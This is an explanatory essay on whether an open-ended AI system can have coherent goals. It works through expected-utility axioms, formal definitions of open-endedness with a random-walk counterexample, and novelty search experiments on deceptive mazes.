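# Can an open-ended AI system have coherent goals when its objective is defined over novel outputs?

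## Goals about states of the world and goals about new outputs

Engineers usually give an AI system a goal by describing a result. A heating controller, for example, must bring a room to 20 degrees Celsius, and after that it only has to hold the temperature there. Other systems must keep producing new things indefinitely, so no result would complete the task. A program instructed to keep designing interesting new chairs is no closer to finishing after it designs an excellent folding chair. That success also changes the task, because a second folding chair of the same kind would no longer be new, and the next design must differ from one more chair than before.

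The controller has a state-based goal, one that ranks conditions of the world regardless of the path that led to them. A room at 20 degrees is equally good whether it warmed up from 15 or cooled down from 25. For the chair designer the path matters, since a drawing that was a good result on Monday can be worthless on Tuesday because it is no longer new. It is not obvious that an objective like this can give a system coherent goals, in the technical sense of preferences that are complete, free of cycles and consistent in how they treat probabilities.

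In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) drew a similar contrast between ordinary machine learning and biological evolution. A learning algorithm produces one or a few solutions and then stops, whereas evolution has kept producing new ones for several billion years. They explain this partly by the fact that new solutions can create new problems. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of survival, and they made the giraffe's way of life possible. A chair that stacks might likewise lead to chairs that lock together in rows. A heating controller's target, by contrast, stays at 20 degrees however often the room reaches it.

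The question matters more now because some researchers think very capable AI will require endless invention. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that people and societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes every human across a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too. The paper doubts that training on ever larger fixed datasets will produce this ability by itself. Tim Rocktäschel, its last author, has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence on much the same idea. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), the founders expect the fastest path to superintelligence to be AI that improves itself using open-ended algorithms. In Amazon's July 2026 press release about a computing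 infrastructure agreement with the company, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, Recursive describes its product as AI that runs experiments on how to improve itself safely and uses the results to choose the next experiment. The outputs of such a system would include changes to the system itself, so any incoherence in its objective could carry over into its successors.

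Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed existing studies and found systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. He did not find that the studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list recursive improvement as one of four possible routes from human-level to superhuman AI, and write that AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

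### The parts of the chair designer

An artefact is one output of a system, such as a program, a proof, a policy, a text or, for the chair designer, a drawing. The stream is the sequence of artefacts x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with no endpoint fixed in advance. The history is everything the system has produced and observed up to a given time. For the chair designer, it includes the drawings so far, the marks they received, and perhaps some sales figures.

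Whether a chair counts as new depends on the observer, meaning whoever or whatever predicts the artefacts. A visitor who has watched the program draw forty four-legged wooden chairs will expect another, so a seat that hangs from the ceiling will surprise her. A historian of furniture may have expected it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can learn nothing from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them but may find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended relative to an observer if the artefacts it produces remain both novel and learnable for that observer.

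The judge is the person, or the part of the system, that scores artefacts and whose scores steer production. It could be a magazine editor who gives marks out of ten, or a second AI model trained to imitate her marks. One person can be both observer and judge, but the roles differ. The observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition watches and predicts without intervening in the system, whereas the judge's marks influence what the system produces. A stream of artefacts could therefore stay novel and learnable to an observer while the judge rewards only low cost. Calling a system open-ended describes its outputs from outside and does not specify what the system aims at, if it aims at anything.

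Suppose the editor gives the first drawing of a folding chair a score of 8, and a week later gives a nearly identical drawing a 2. Her score then depends on both the drawing and the history before it. Most of the difficulties about coherence come from this dependence on history.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

Decision theory starts from preference, which is a relation between two options. An agent prefers the hanging chair to the folding chair if it ranks the hanging chair higher, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. A utility function represents such a ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to options the agent prefers. For the heating controller, one possible utility function is minus the temperature's distance from 20 degrees.

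Numbers that record only order are called ordinal, and they carry less information than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with an example that is easy to adapt to chairs. Suppose the program can try one of two drawing techniques, each with even odds between two results. The first yields a chair with utility 2 or 4, and the second yields one with utility 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first technique. But if the numbers record only order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and then the averages are 3 and 5. A program that looks for new designs has to take such gambles all the time, and a judge who only ranks chairs hasn't given it enough information to choose between them.

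To get numbers that support averages, one asks about gambles directly. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Take a copied stool, a decent folding chair and a brilliant hanging chair, in rising order of preference. Set the stool at 0 and the hanging chair at 1. Then find the chance of the hanging chair, with the stool as the consolation prize, that the agent regards as exactly as good as the folding chair for certain. If that chance is three quarters, the folding chair has utility 3/4. This matches the gamble's expected utility, which is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over the results:

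EU = (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

The zero and unit of a utility scale can be chosen freely. If the stool is set at 1 and the hanging chair at 5, the folding chair has a utility of 4, and the preferences are the same as before. A chair therefore has no absolute utility. Two editors' utilities also don't share a scale, so adding them requires a further assumption about how they compare.

### The four axioms

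Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the expected-utility formula. They considered lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. Faced with a rocking chair and a bar stool, it ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: rankings carry over. If the rocking chair is at least as good as the bar stool, and the hanging chair at least as good as the rocking chair, then the hanging chair is at least as good as the bar stool.
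- Continuity: for a worse, a middling and a better outcome, some gamble between the worse and the better is exactly as good as the middling one. Some mixture of a collapsing chair and a brilliant one matches a decent one for certain.
- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both sides leaves a ranking as it was. An agent that prefers the rocking chair to the bar stool also prefers a coin toss between rocking chair and bench to a coin toss between bar stool and bench.

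Their theorem, in the encyclopedia's version, concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Philosophers dispute several of the axioms. Many deny that rationality demands Completeness, because an agent may have no view on some pairs. Most decision theorists accept Richard Jeffrey's weaker requirement, which allows gaps as long as the agent could fill them without violating the other axioms. Independence has a well-known counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets in a hundred pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400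 when the remaining tickets pay nothing. The two choices differ only in whether the other 66 tickets pay $2,400 or nothing, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so the pair of preferences violates Independence. One defence of Independence is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, which makes it a different and worse outcome than winning nothing otherwise. If the description of the outcome includes the regret, the preferences no longer violate Independence.

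The theorem doesn't restrict what an agent may want, so a program that ranks ugly chairs above beautiful ones can satisfy all four axioms. It also takes probabilities as given, whereas a chair designer has to estimate how a new technique will turn out. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the theorem doesn't prove that an agent who breaks the axioms will end up worse off. That conclusion needs a separate argument, usually one about money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leave it with what it started with and less money.

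The independence axiom is especially easy to misapply here because it concerns outcomes that exclude each other, such as a coin landing heads or tails. Two chairs in the same stream of outputs can both occur, so the first can reduce the value of the second without violating the axiom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can derive a utility function from preferences, or start with a utility function and derive preferences from it. Economists who study people tend to do the first. Engineers do the second, because they write the scoring rule before the system has chosen anything. If the rule gives every outcome on a fixed list one number, and the system picks whatever has the highest expected number, then all four axioms hold automatically. The heating controller's goal satisfies them in this way. For the chair designer, someone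 first has to say what the outcomes are, and the list of them keeps growing.

### Three questions that are easily run together

"Can the chair designer have coherent goals?" is really three questions, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

One question is whether the objective is well defined, meaning that it gives a definite result for anything the system might produce. "Interesting new chairs" is not well defined until someone specifies an observer, a judge and a record of existing chairs, and changing any of these changes the objective. Stanley and colleagues observe that gears on a bicycle are an innovation only if the world has hills and people care about climbing them. Whether something counts as an innovation therefore depends on the setting, but the answer can still be exact once someone has specified that setting.

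A well-defined objective may still produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose a judge compares chairs in pairs, always by the most striking difference between them. Chair B beats chair A because it is more comfortable, and chair C beats B because it is much lighter. Between A and C, the most striking difference is looks, and A wins. Each verdict is definite, but the judge prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which violates Transitivity.

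The program's ranking may also depend on what it has already drawn. Suppose it ranks a folding chair above a rocking chair on Monday, draws the folding chair, and reverses the ranking on Tuesday. This may be consistent, because the options may not be the same on the two days. Decision theorists already require the description of an outcome to include everything that matters to its value, so "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" are separate outcomes. "The first folding chair" and "the second folding chair" could be separate in the same way, and one would then assign utility to whole histories instead of single drawings. But if any change of ranking can count as a change of option, no behaviour would be inconsistent, and the axioms would test nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the same worry about expected utility theory in general, along with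 the reply that there must be some limit on which differences an agent may reasonably care about.

The remaining question is whether a program trained on the objective would hold it as a goal. The answer depends largely on what "preference" means. On one view, a preference is just a disposition to choose, so any program that always outputs something has complete preferences by default. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and it takes much more to show that a program has those. The standard theorem is of limited help, because the agents it seems suited to describe are, as Elliott puts it in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, highly idealised, with perfectly coherent and infinitely precise degrees of belief. A program trained to design chairs is nothing like that. Rewarding it for every drawing that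 the editor marks highly might leave it with a disposition to draw chairs that photograph well. As long as the editor works from photographs, nobody could tell from the marks whether it had that disposition or the goal of designing interesting chairs.

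## What "open-ended" means

Researchers use "open-ended" to mean different things. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term in 2022, and found that very few papers on "open-ended learning" try to define it. The earliest use they found in connection with intelligent machines is in a 1969 article by A. V. Reader, who argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks because they can learn, and that a machine could keep up with them only by learning too.

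### From simulated evolution to machine learning

Much of the early work on open-endedness came from artificial life, a field that studies living things by building simplified versions of them, often programs in which digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete. Most of these simulations produced some novelties and then settled into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, which evolution on Earth has not done. To find out what was missing, researchers first needed a way to tell whether a simulation was still producing anything new.

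In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau and several colleagues developed evolutionary activity statistics for this purpose. Each component of the system, such as a gene variant, has a counter that rises while it survives. A useless mutation tends to vanish quickly, so its count stays low. The researcher also makes a "shadow" run to find out how high a count can climb by luck. This run has the same rates of birth and death, but which organisms reproduce or die is random. A component whose count rises well above the shadow run's level has probably lasted because it was useful. If new components keep crossing that level, the system is still producing adaptations.

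These statistics show that something useful keeps arriving but reveal little about what it is. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) mentions a proposal to extend them to distinguish between types of evolution as well. The statistics are also hard to apply to the chair designer, whose drawings neither survive nor die unless someone decides which ones to keep.

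Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, looked for causes instead of symptoms. They proposed four conditions that an evolving system has to meet:

- An individual must satisfy some minimal criterion before it can reproduce.
- The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of satisfying that criterion.
- Individuals must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world.
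- The way the system encodes individuals must not cap how complex they can become.

They illustrated the conditions with Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured pixels. Its creatures wander in search of a spot that matches their own colours, and they can reproduce only if they plant themselves there. A planted creature becomes part of the landscape, which gives later creatures with similar colours somewhere to plant themselves. Soros's dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, describes the conditions as hypotheses and tests them with experiments in Chromaria.

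The four conditions concern the mechanisms of evolution, and a program can draw chairs without using any of those mechanisms. Artificial life researchers have themselves moved towards defining open-ended evolution by its results. Channon and colleagues report a good deal of agreement about what those results are, chiefly continuing adaptive novelty and continuing growth in complexity, but less agreement about what produces them. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) starts from a similar rough definition, the ability to keep producing novelty, complexity or both.

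Novelty, however, has to be defined relative to a particular model of the system, as Wolfgang Banzhaf pointed out in a talk summarised by Taylor et al. in *Open-Ended Evolution*. If the model describes a chair by the lengths of its four legs, a taller chair only changes the values of those variables, but a chair that hangs from the ceiling doesn't fit the model. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish variation within the model from innovation, which forces a change in the model, and from emergence, which changes the concepts used to build models.

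Sigaud and colleagues made this relativity part of their definition. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, the process will later generate something new from the observer's perspective. Other researchers had tied the term to several properties, such as autonomy, curiosity and a capacity for abstraction, and Sigaud and colleagues wanted to isolate one. Under their definition, the process must generate infinitely many different artefacts, because however many have appeared by time t, at least one more will appear later, and the same is true from that later time. A program that cycles forever through the same fifty chairs is therefore not open-ended, even though its output keeps changing.

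The definition is easy to satisfy. Sigaud and colleagues describe one agent whose goal is to count to ever larger numbers and another that must travel at ever higher speeds, which approach the highest it can reach. An undemanding observer would have to call both open-ended. As one remedy, they suggest an observer who accepts only artefacts that are "interestingly new", but this requires an explanation of what makes an artefact interesting.

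### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues tried to provide that explanation with a definition based on prediction. An observer sees the first t artefacts in a stream and forms a statistical model of the stream. She uses the model to predict a later artefact, number T, and a loss function ℓ(t, T) measures her error. E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over any randomness in the system, as if she had watched many identical copies of it.

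The stream is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the observer predicts later and later artefacts using only what it knew at time t. For each of these artefacts, there is a later one that is harder to predict.

The stream is learnable if, for every T and for all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The second condition is that, for a fixed artefact T, the observer predicts it better the more of the stream she has seen. An open-ended system has to meet both conditions.

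Novelty is the more lenient requirement. It allows long stretches of easy artefacts, as long as a harder one eventually follows. Learnability, as written, has no exceptions, so a system would fail it if the observer learned nothing from a single artefact about some later one.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a laboratory that publishes papers and a research student elsewhere who reads them. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. But reading the earlier papers in a line of work makes the later ones easier to predict, and although the later ones still surprise the student, they make sense afterwards.

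The definition excludes a noisy television that displays only random dots, because its output is not novel. An observer can learn the odds of each dot being bright or dark, and her predictions improve as she does. Once she knows the odds, her remaining error is aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from pure chance, and no later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one. Strictly, the television fails the formula for novelty even while she is still learning. At any fixed t, her expected error is the same for the thousandth frame and the millionth, because both come from the same distribution.

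Now suppose somebody keeps switching the television to a randomly chosen channel, and each channel has its own pattern. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the channels she has seen do not help her predict the next one, so the television is novel but not learnable.

### The observer, the loss and the time horizon

As with the aircraft designs, whether a stream is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues also give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The artefacts are the successive strategies it arrives at during training. An expert player can find them both surprising and instructive. An average player is surprised earlier in training, and at some point stops learning from the strategies because she can't work out how to use such strange moves in her own games. An oracle that already knows the perfect strategy, and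 predicts how often each AlphaZero strategy would win against it, finds none of them novel.

A system can pass for a human expert without having explored everything. Other researchers later found strategies that beat programs built on AlphaZero's design, including some simple enough for amateurs to learn.

The loss function matters as much as the observer. Hughes and colleagues think the loss already expresses what is interesting, so they don't add interestingness as a separate condition. The interesting features of an artefact, in their view, are the ones the observer has decided to predict. In their example, a research student ignores a paper's font and pays attention to its method. Similarly, if an observer of chairs scored only her predictions of their shape, a program that only repainted its chairs would offer her nothing new.

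The one restriction on this freedom is that the observer must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise she could ignore the artefacts, invent an interesting stream of her own, and credit the system with it.

The definition also covers an endless future, which nobody can observe, so Hughes and colleagues introduce a time horizon τ and call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for times before τ. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a vast set of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. They put its horizon at roughly a month of training, because AdA kept acquiring surprising new abilities until then, when the novelty began to level off. They attribute the plateau to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

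An observer's memory can limit how long a system seems open-ended to her. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order might experience the series as open-ended until her memory fills up and she starts forgetting old articles as she reads new ones. If she has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to understand, and having read more articles no longer helps her. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued on related grounds that the language models of the time were not open-ended. An observer who could model the fixed dataset behind such a model would eventually stop being surprised by its outputs, although people, with their smaller memories, might not notice this limit. They allowed that retraining a model on new data, or adding new material to its context, could change this.

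At the other extreme, a horizon can be so long that it hardly matters. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* describes life on Earth as "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales. The biosphere is finite, but it has shown no clear sign of running out of new forms in about four billion years.

Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artefact as a string of bits, using what she has already seen to shorten the code. She may discard details as long as the error stays below a set threshold. The stream is novel if some later artefact always needs a longer code, and learnable if a longer history shortens the code for any given artefact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions, but they don't prove it.

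### A random walk that passes

A very simple system shows how permissive the two conditions are. The example does not seem to have been published, although the counting and speed examples from Sigaud and colleagues are similar. A program starts from 0 and tosses a fair coin before each output. On heads it adds 1 to its last number, on tails it subtracts 1, and then it prints the result. The stream might begin 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0. This process is called a random walk.

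An observer who has seen the first t numbers wants to predict number T. The remaining tosses are as likely to push the total up as down, so her best forecast is the last number she saw. Her error is then the sum of the T − t steps still to come, each of them +1 or −1. When she squares that sum, every step contributes its own square, which is 1. The products of different steps average out to zero, because the tosses are independent. Her expected squared error is therefore

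E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

For the first few values this gives:

| Numbers seen so far (t) | Error for number 4 | Error for number 5 | Error for number 6 | Error for number 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The walk is novel because the error grows along every row, and it is learnable because the error shrinks down every column. A machine that tosses coins and keeps a running total is therefore open-ended for this observer.

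The compression version gives the same result on average. An ideal code for the final number takes 1 bit with one toss to go, 1.5 bits with two, about 1.81 with three and about 2.03 with four. The walk also passes Sigaud and colleagues' test if the observer counts every number she hasn't seen before as new, because with probability one the walk will keep reaching new highs and lows forever.

No observer, however clever, can get the expected squared error below T − t without knowing future tosses. This weakens one of the replies that Hughes and colleagues give to the charge that their definition is subjective. They suggest that all reasonable observers might approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting that gives more weight to simpler explanations of the data, in which case they would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. But good predictors who score themselves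 on the walk's position would agree that a running total of coin tosses is open-ended.

The walk no longer counts as open-ended if the observer predicts its steps instead of its positions. Her best forecast for any step is 0, halfway between +1 and −1, and her squared error is 1 for every t and every T. No step is harder to predict than another, and seeing more of the walk doesn't improve her forecasts, so both conditions fail. Yet the steps and positions contain the same information, because anyone who knows that the walk started at 0 can work out either list from the other.

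Hughes and colleagues would probably reply that the definition should behave this way, since the loss represents what the observer finds interesting. A gambler whose winnings follow the walk cares about its position, while someone who wants to know how the machine works cares about the steps. This reply is consistent, but it means that telling invention from drift depends mostly on the choice of loss. The observer also has to fix the loss before she knows anything about the system, so she can't switch to a loss based on the steps once she notices the coin tosses.

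A second reply is to estimate the aleatoric part of the loss and subtract it, which Hughes and colleagues suggest may help in practice. They write that averaging removes aleatoric uncertainty in principle. That is right for the noisy television, where the noise is fresh in every frame and adds the same amount to every prediction. In the walk, the noise accumulates, and T − t remains after averaging. For an observer who knows that the coin is fair, all of T − t is chance, so subtracting it leaves zero everywhere and the walk fails the definition. This looks like the better repair, although it requires the observer to know how much of her error is chance, which is hard with an unfamiliar stream.

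An appendix to the same paper gives a probabilistic version of learnability, which requires that the actual error be unlikely to stay the same or grow when the observer sees more. Suppose that two tosses remain in the walk. If they cancel out, the forecast made before them is exactly right, and the forecast made between them is off by 1. If they agree, waiting for the first toss cuts the squared error from 4 to 1. The extra observation makes the forecast worse half the time, even though the average squared error falls from 2 to 1. With three tosses left, an observer who waits for two of them gains nothing three times out of four, because her squared error is then always 1, and without waiting it would already have been 1 in six of the eight possible sequences. No other choice of times in the walk gives a higher chance of gaining nothing. Hughes and colleagues call this version weaker than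 the original, but the walk passes the original and fails this one unless the permitted probability of gaining nothing is above three quarters. The drawback of this version is that it would also exclude streams from which an observer does learn, but so slowly that luck often outweighs the benefit of one more artefact.

A similar case arose in artificial life in 2019, when Arend Hintze presented a simple evolving program that he claimed met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. He concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of continuing to search for open-endedness. Taylor disagreed in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) and used his own framework to identify the model's limitations. When a trivial system passes a test, one can conclude either that the concept is trivial or that the test misses part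 of it. The second conclusion seems right for the random walk, because subtracting the chance component excludes the walk but not the research laboratory.

### Whether open-endedness can be measured

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think attempts to quantify open-endedness miss the point. Any measure depends on a model of the system, which lists what can vary. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, which the measure will not register. They support this argument with eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of symbols act on one another and parasites can spread. The strings evolved various defences against the parasites, and Stepney and Hickinbotham had to develop new measures to analyse some of these. Channon and colleagues summarise their advice as starting with general measures and then moving on to measures designed for the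 particular system.

Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree, and hold that quantifying open-endedness is possible and important. Their observer avoids part of the objection because she updates her model with every artefact. But her loss function stays the same, so the rest of the objection still applies. If she scores predictions of a chair's outline, and the program begins to invent new joints that leave the outline unchanged, her loss will not measure the change. Adding joints to the loss at that point would break the rule that she must fix it in advance.

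*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) presents a theory of living things in which an open-ended organisation keeps rebuilding the variables, the ways of measuring and even the norms that determine what counts as success for it. Any loss function fixed at the start would soon stop measuring success for such a system.

Another obstacle is that confirming that an agent keeps finding new goals would take forever, as Sigaud and colleagues note. They suggest plotting how many new goals it has found and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, rather than approaching a fixed ceiling. Over any finite run, though, a logarithm and a curve that is about to flatten out can look almost the same. Sigaud and colleagues also discuss a more practical test, in which an agent explores freely for a long period and then faces tasks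 it has not seen, but they concede that this doesn't evaluate open-endedness itself.

Claims about a limited period are easier to check. Hughes and colleagues propose asking people how novel and learnable they find the artefacts, using a language model as a judge, or training a predictor on the stream of artefacts and recording its errors. Any of these could show whether a program that designs chairs was still surprising and instructive to a particular audience last month. Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection is stronger against forecasts, because an audience that has watched the program for a month can't know which features of a chair will matter in ten years.

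### Novelty without improvement

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, also object that an agent may keep producing strategies that are both novel and learnable without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. They instead define open-endedness by how much useful information an agent needs to keep raising its reward.

The random walk supports their point that a system can be open-ended without improving, since nothing in it gets better. Sigaud and colleagues accept that this is also true of their own definition and call it the main limitation of their work. AlphaZero did improve, but that was because the rules of Go determine who wins. An observer could have found its strategies novel and learnable even if its play had been getting steadily worse in instructive ways.

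Whether this is a fault depends on what we use the word "open-ended" for. *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* applies it to systems that endlessly improve, produce novelty or become more complex, so a system can qualify without improving. A program that keeps drawing surprising and instructive chairs is doing something worth naming, even if the later chairs are no more comfortable. The objection also doesn't refute the thesis that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because that thesis doesn't imply that every open-ended system gets more capable. But Zhu and Van Roy do show that we can't infer that a system is getting better at something just because it is open-ended.

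### Why the definition is not yet an objective

Researchers have used the definition of Hughes and colleagues mainly to test whether a system is open-ended. *ROTATE* (2025) argues that its method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners satisfies both conditions. If it does, the method counts as open-ended, but the test does not show whether it is more open-ended than another method that also passes.

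A system needs more than this definition to choose between options. Suppose one chair program would pass by exploring new materials and another by exploring new shapes. The definition doesn't rank them. It also doesn't distinguish the random walk from a walk with steps twice as long, which has an expected squared error of 4(T − t) and passes in the same way. Assigning 1 to every system that passes and 0 to every system that fails would produce complete and transitive preferences, but an agent with those preferences would be indifferent between any two systems that pass, such as a running total of coin tosses and a highly inventive research laboratory.

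A less obvious difficulty is that the conditions apply to the system rather than to the particular stream it produces, because they use averages over everything the system might have produced. Suppose someone records one run of the random walk and builds a second machine that replays the recording. The observer, who still takes the last number as her forecast, sees the same numbers from both machines. But the replay involves no chance, so its average error is the error that actually occurs. Wherever two steps in the recording cancel out, her error rises from 0 to 1 as she sees more. The replay therefore fails the learnability condition and is not open-ended for her, even though the original machine is.

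This matters for expected utility because the random walk is a gamble over possible recordings. Almost every recording fails when a machine replays it, and the only exceptions, the two that go steadily up or steadily down, have probability zero. Suppose every failing machine has the value 0, and a machine that can produce only one stream is worth as much as that stream. The random walk should then have the value 0, but it passes, so its value is 1. No utility function over streams can produce that pattern. An agent that wanted to be open-ended in this sense would judge gambles by something other than the average value of their results.

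Hughes and colleagues do not present their definition as a goal. They discuss an earlier design by Minqi Jiang and colleagues that explicitly optimises a mixture of learning potential, diversity and relevance, and note that these quantities differ in detail from their own definitions of novelty and learnability. They leave to future work when such a design would count as open-ended and whether open-endedness can be optimised directly. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), who adopt the definition in *Position* to analyse safety risks, go further and write that open-ended AI lacks the stabilising objective that a fixed reward function gives an ordinary learning system.

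Other accounts of open-endedness make it easier to compare degrees. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring progress by how small and reusable a system's set of building blocks becomes, and how much the range of things it can build from them grows. A chair program that learned to make twice as many kinds of chair from half as many parts would have made progress on both counts. If the number of parts and the range of chairs both doubled, someone would have to decide how to weigh the wider range against the larger number of parts.

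For practical purposes, Hughes and colleagues suggest placing a stand-in for the observer inside the system to steer it towards artefacts that the real observer would find novel and learnable. The program uses the stand-in's scores to choose which chair to draw next, so the stand-in has to score the drawings made so far, without seeing the rest of the endless stream.

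## How a new output is scored

The simplest score for a drawing is its distance from earlier drawings. Most evolutionary programs keep a population of candidate designs, score each one on how well it does a task, and breed the next generation from the highest scorers. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, works the same way but scores each candidate only on its distance from earlier ones.

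### Novelty search step by step

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the full method. Applied to chairs, it would work like this:

1. Describe each candidate by a few numbers, such as the height and width of its seat in centimetres. Lehman and Stanley call this description a behaviour, since the candidates in their main experiments control robots.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of the candidate, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates, and average the distances to them.
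3. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest averages.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its average is above a fixed threshold.

In symbols, the score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and d the distance between two descriptions.

Suppose k is 3 and the program draws a chair with a seat 40 cm high and 50 cm wide. Its three nearest neighbours have seats measuring 43 by 54, 46 by 42 and 49 by 38 cm. The nearest differs by 3 cm in height and 4 cm in width, so by Pythagoras it is 5 cm away. The others are 10 and 15 cm away. The new chair therefore scores (5 + 10 + 15)/3 = 10, and if the threshold is 4, it enters the archive.

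Now the program draws the same chair again. Its three nearest neighbours are the first copy, at distance 0, and the chairs at distances 5 and 10, so its score is 5. A third copy would score 1.67 and stay out of the archive. If a candidate in a distant part of the space scored 8 both times, the program would rank the 40-by-50 chair above it the first time and below it the second. The choice of k determines how quickly the score falls with repetition. With k = 1, the second copy would already score 0.

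The scores also depend on how chairs are measured. Suppose the archive contains a single chair, 45 cm high and 45 cm wide. A stool that is 20 cm taller scores 20, and a bench that is 15 cm wider scores 15. If widths are recorded in millimetres and heights in centimetres, the bench scores 150, more than the stool. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure has to suit the domain. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011) investigates when changing how outputs are described reduces the computation the search needs.

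### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley wanted to show that searching for novelty can solve a problem that searching for the solution cannot. They used mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steered a simulated robot, which had six sensors for nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. An established evolutionary algorithm called NEAT bred the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections.

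In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the goal when its time ran out. In another, the score measured the novelty of the robot's behaviour, as described by its final position. A control version assigned scores at random. All other settings were the same. Each version had 40 runs on each maze, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

| Basis of the score | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average robots tested | Hard maze, runs solved |
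|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the same paper gives four successes instead of three for closeness on the hard maze.)

To solve the hard maze, a robot has to travel away from the goal first. When robots are scored by how close they finish to the goal, those that stop in a dead end just short of it keep being chosen to reproduce. Under the novelty score, finishing in that dead end earns less as more robots do it, so robots that finish elsewhere get a chance to reproduce. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with closeness found more exact ones.

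Novelty search also did better on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was the score. Its best walker covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best walker scored on distance.

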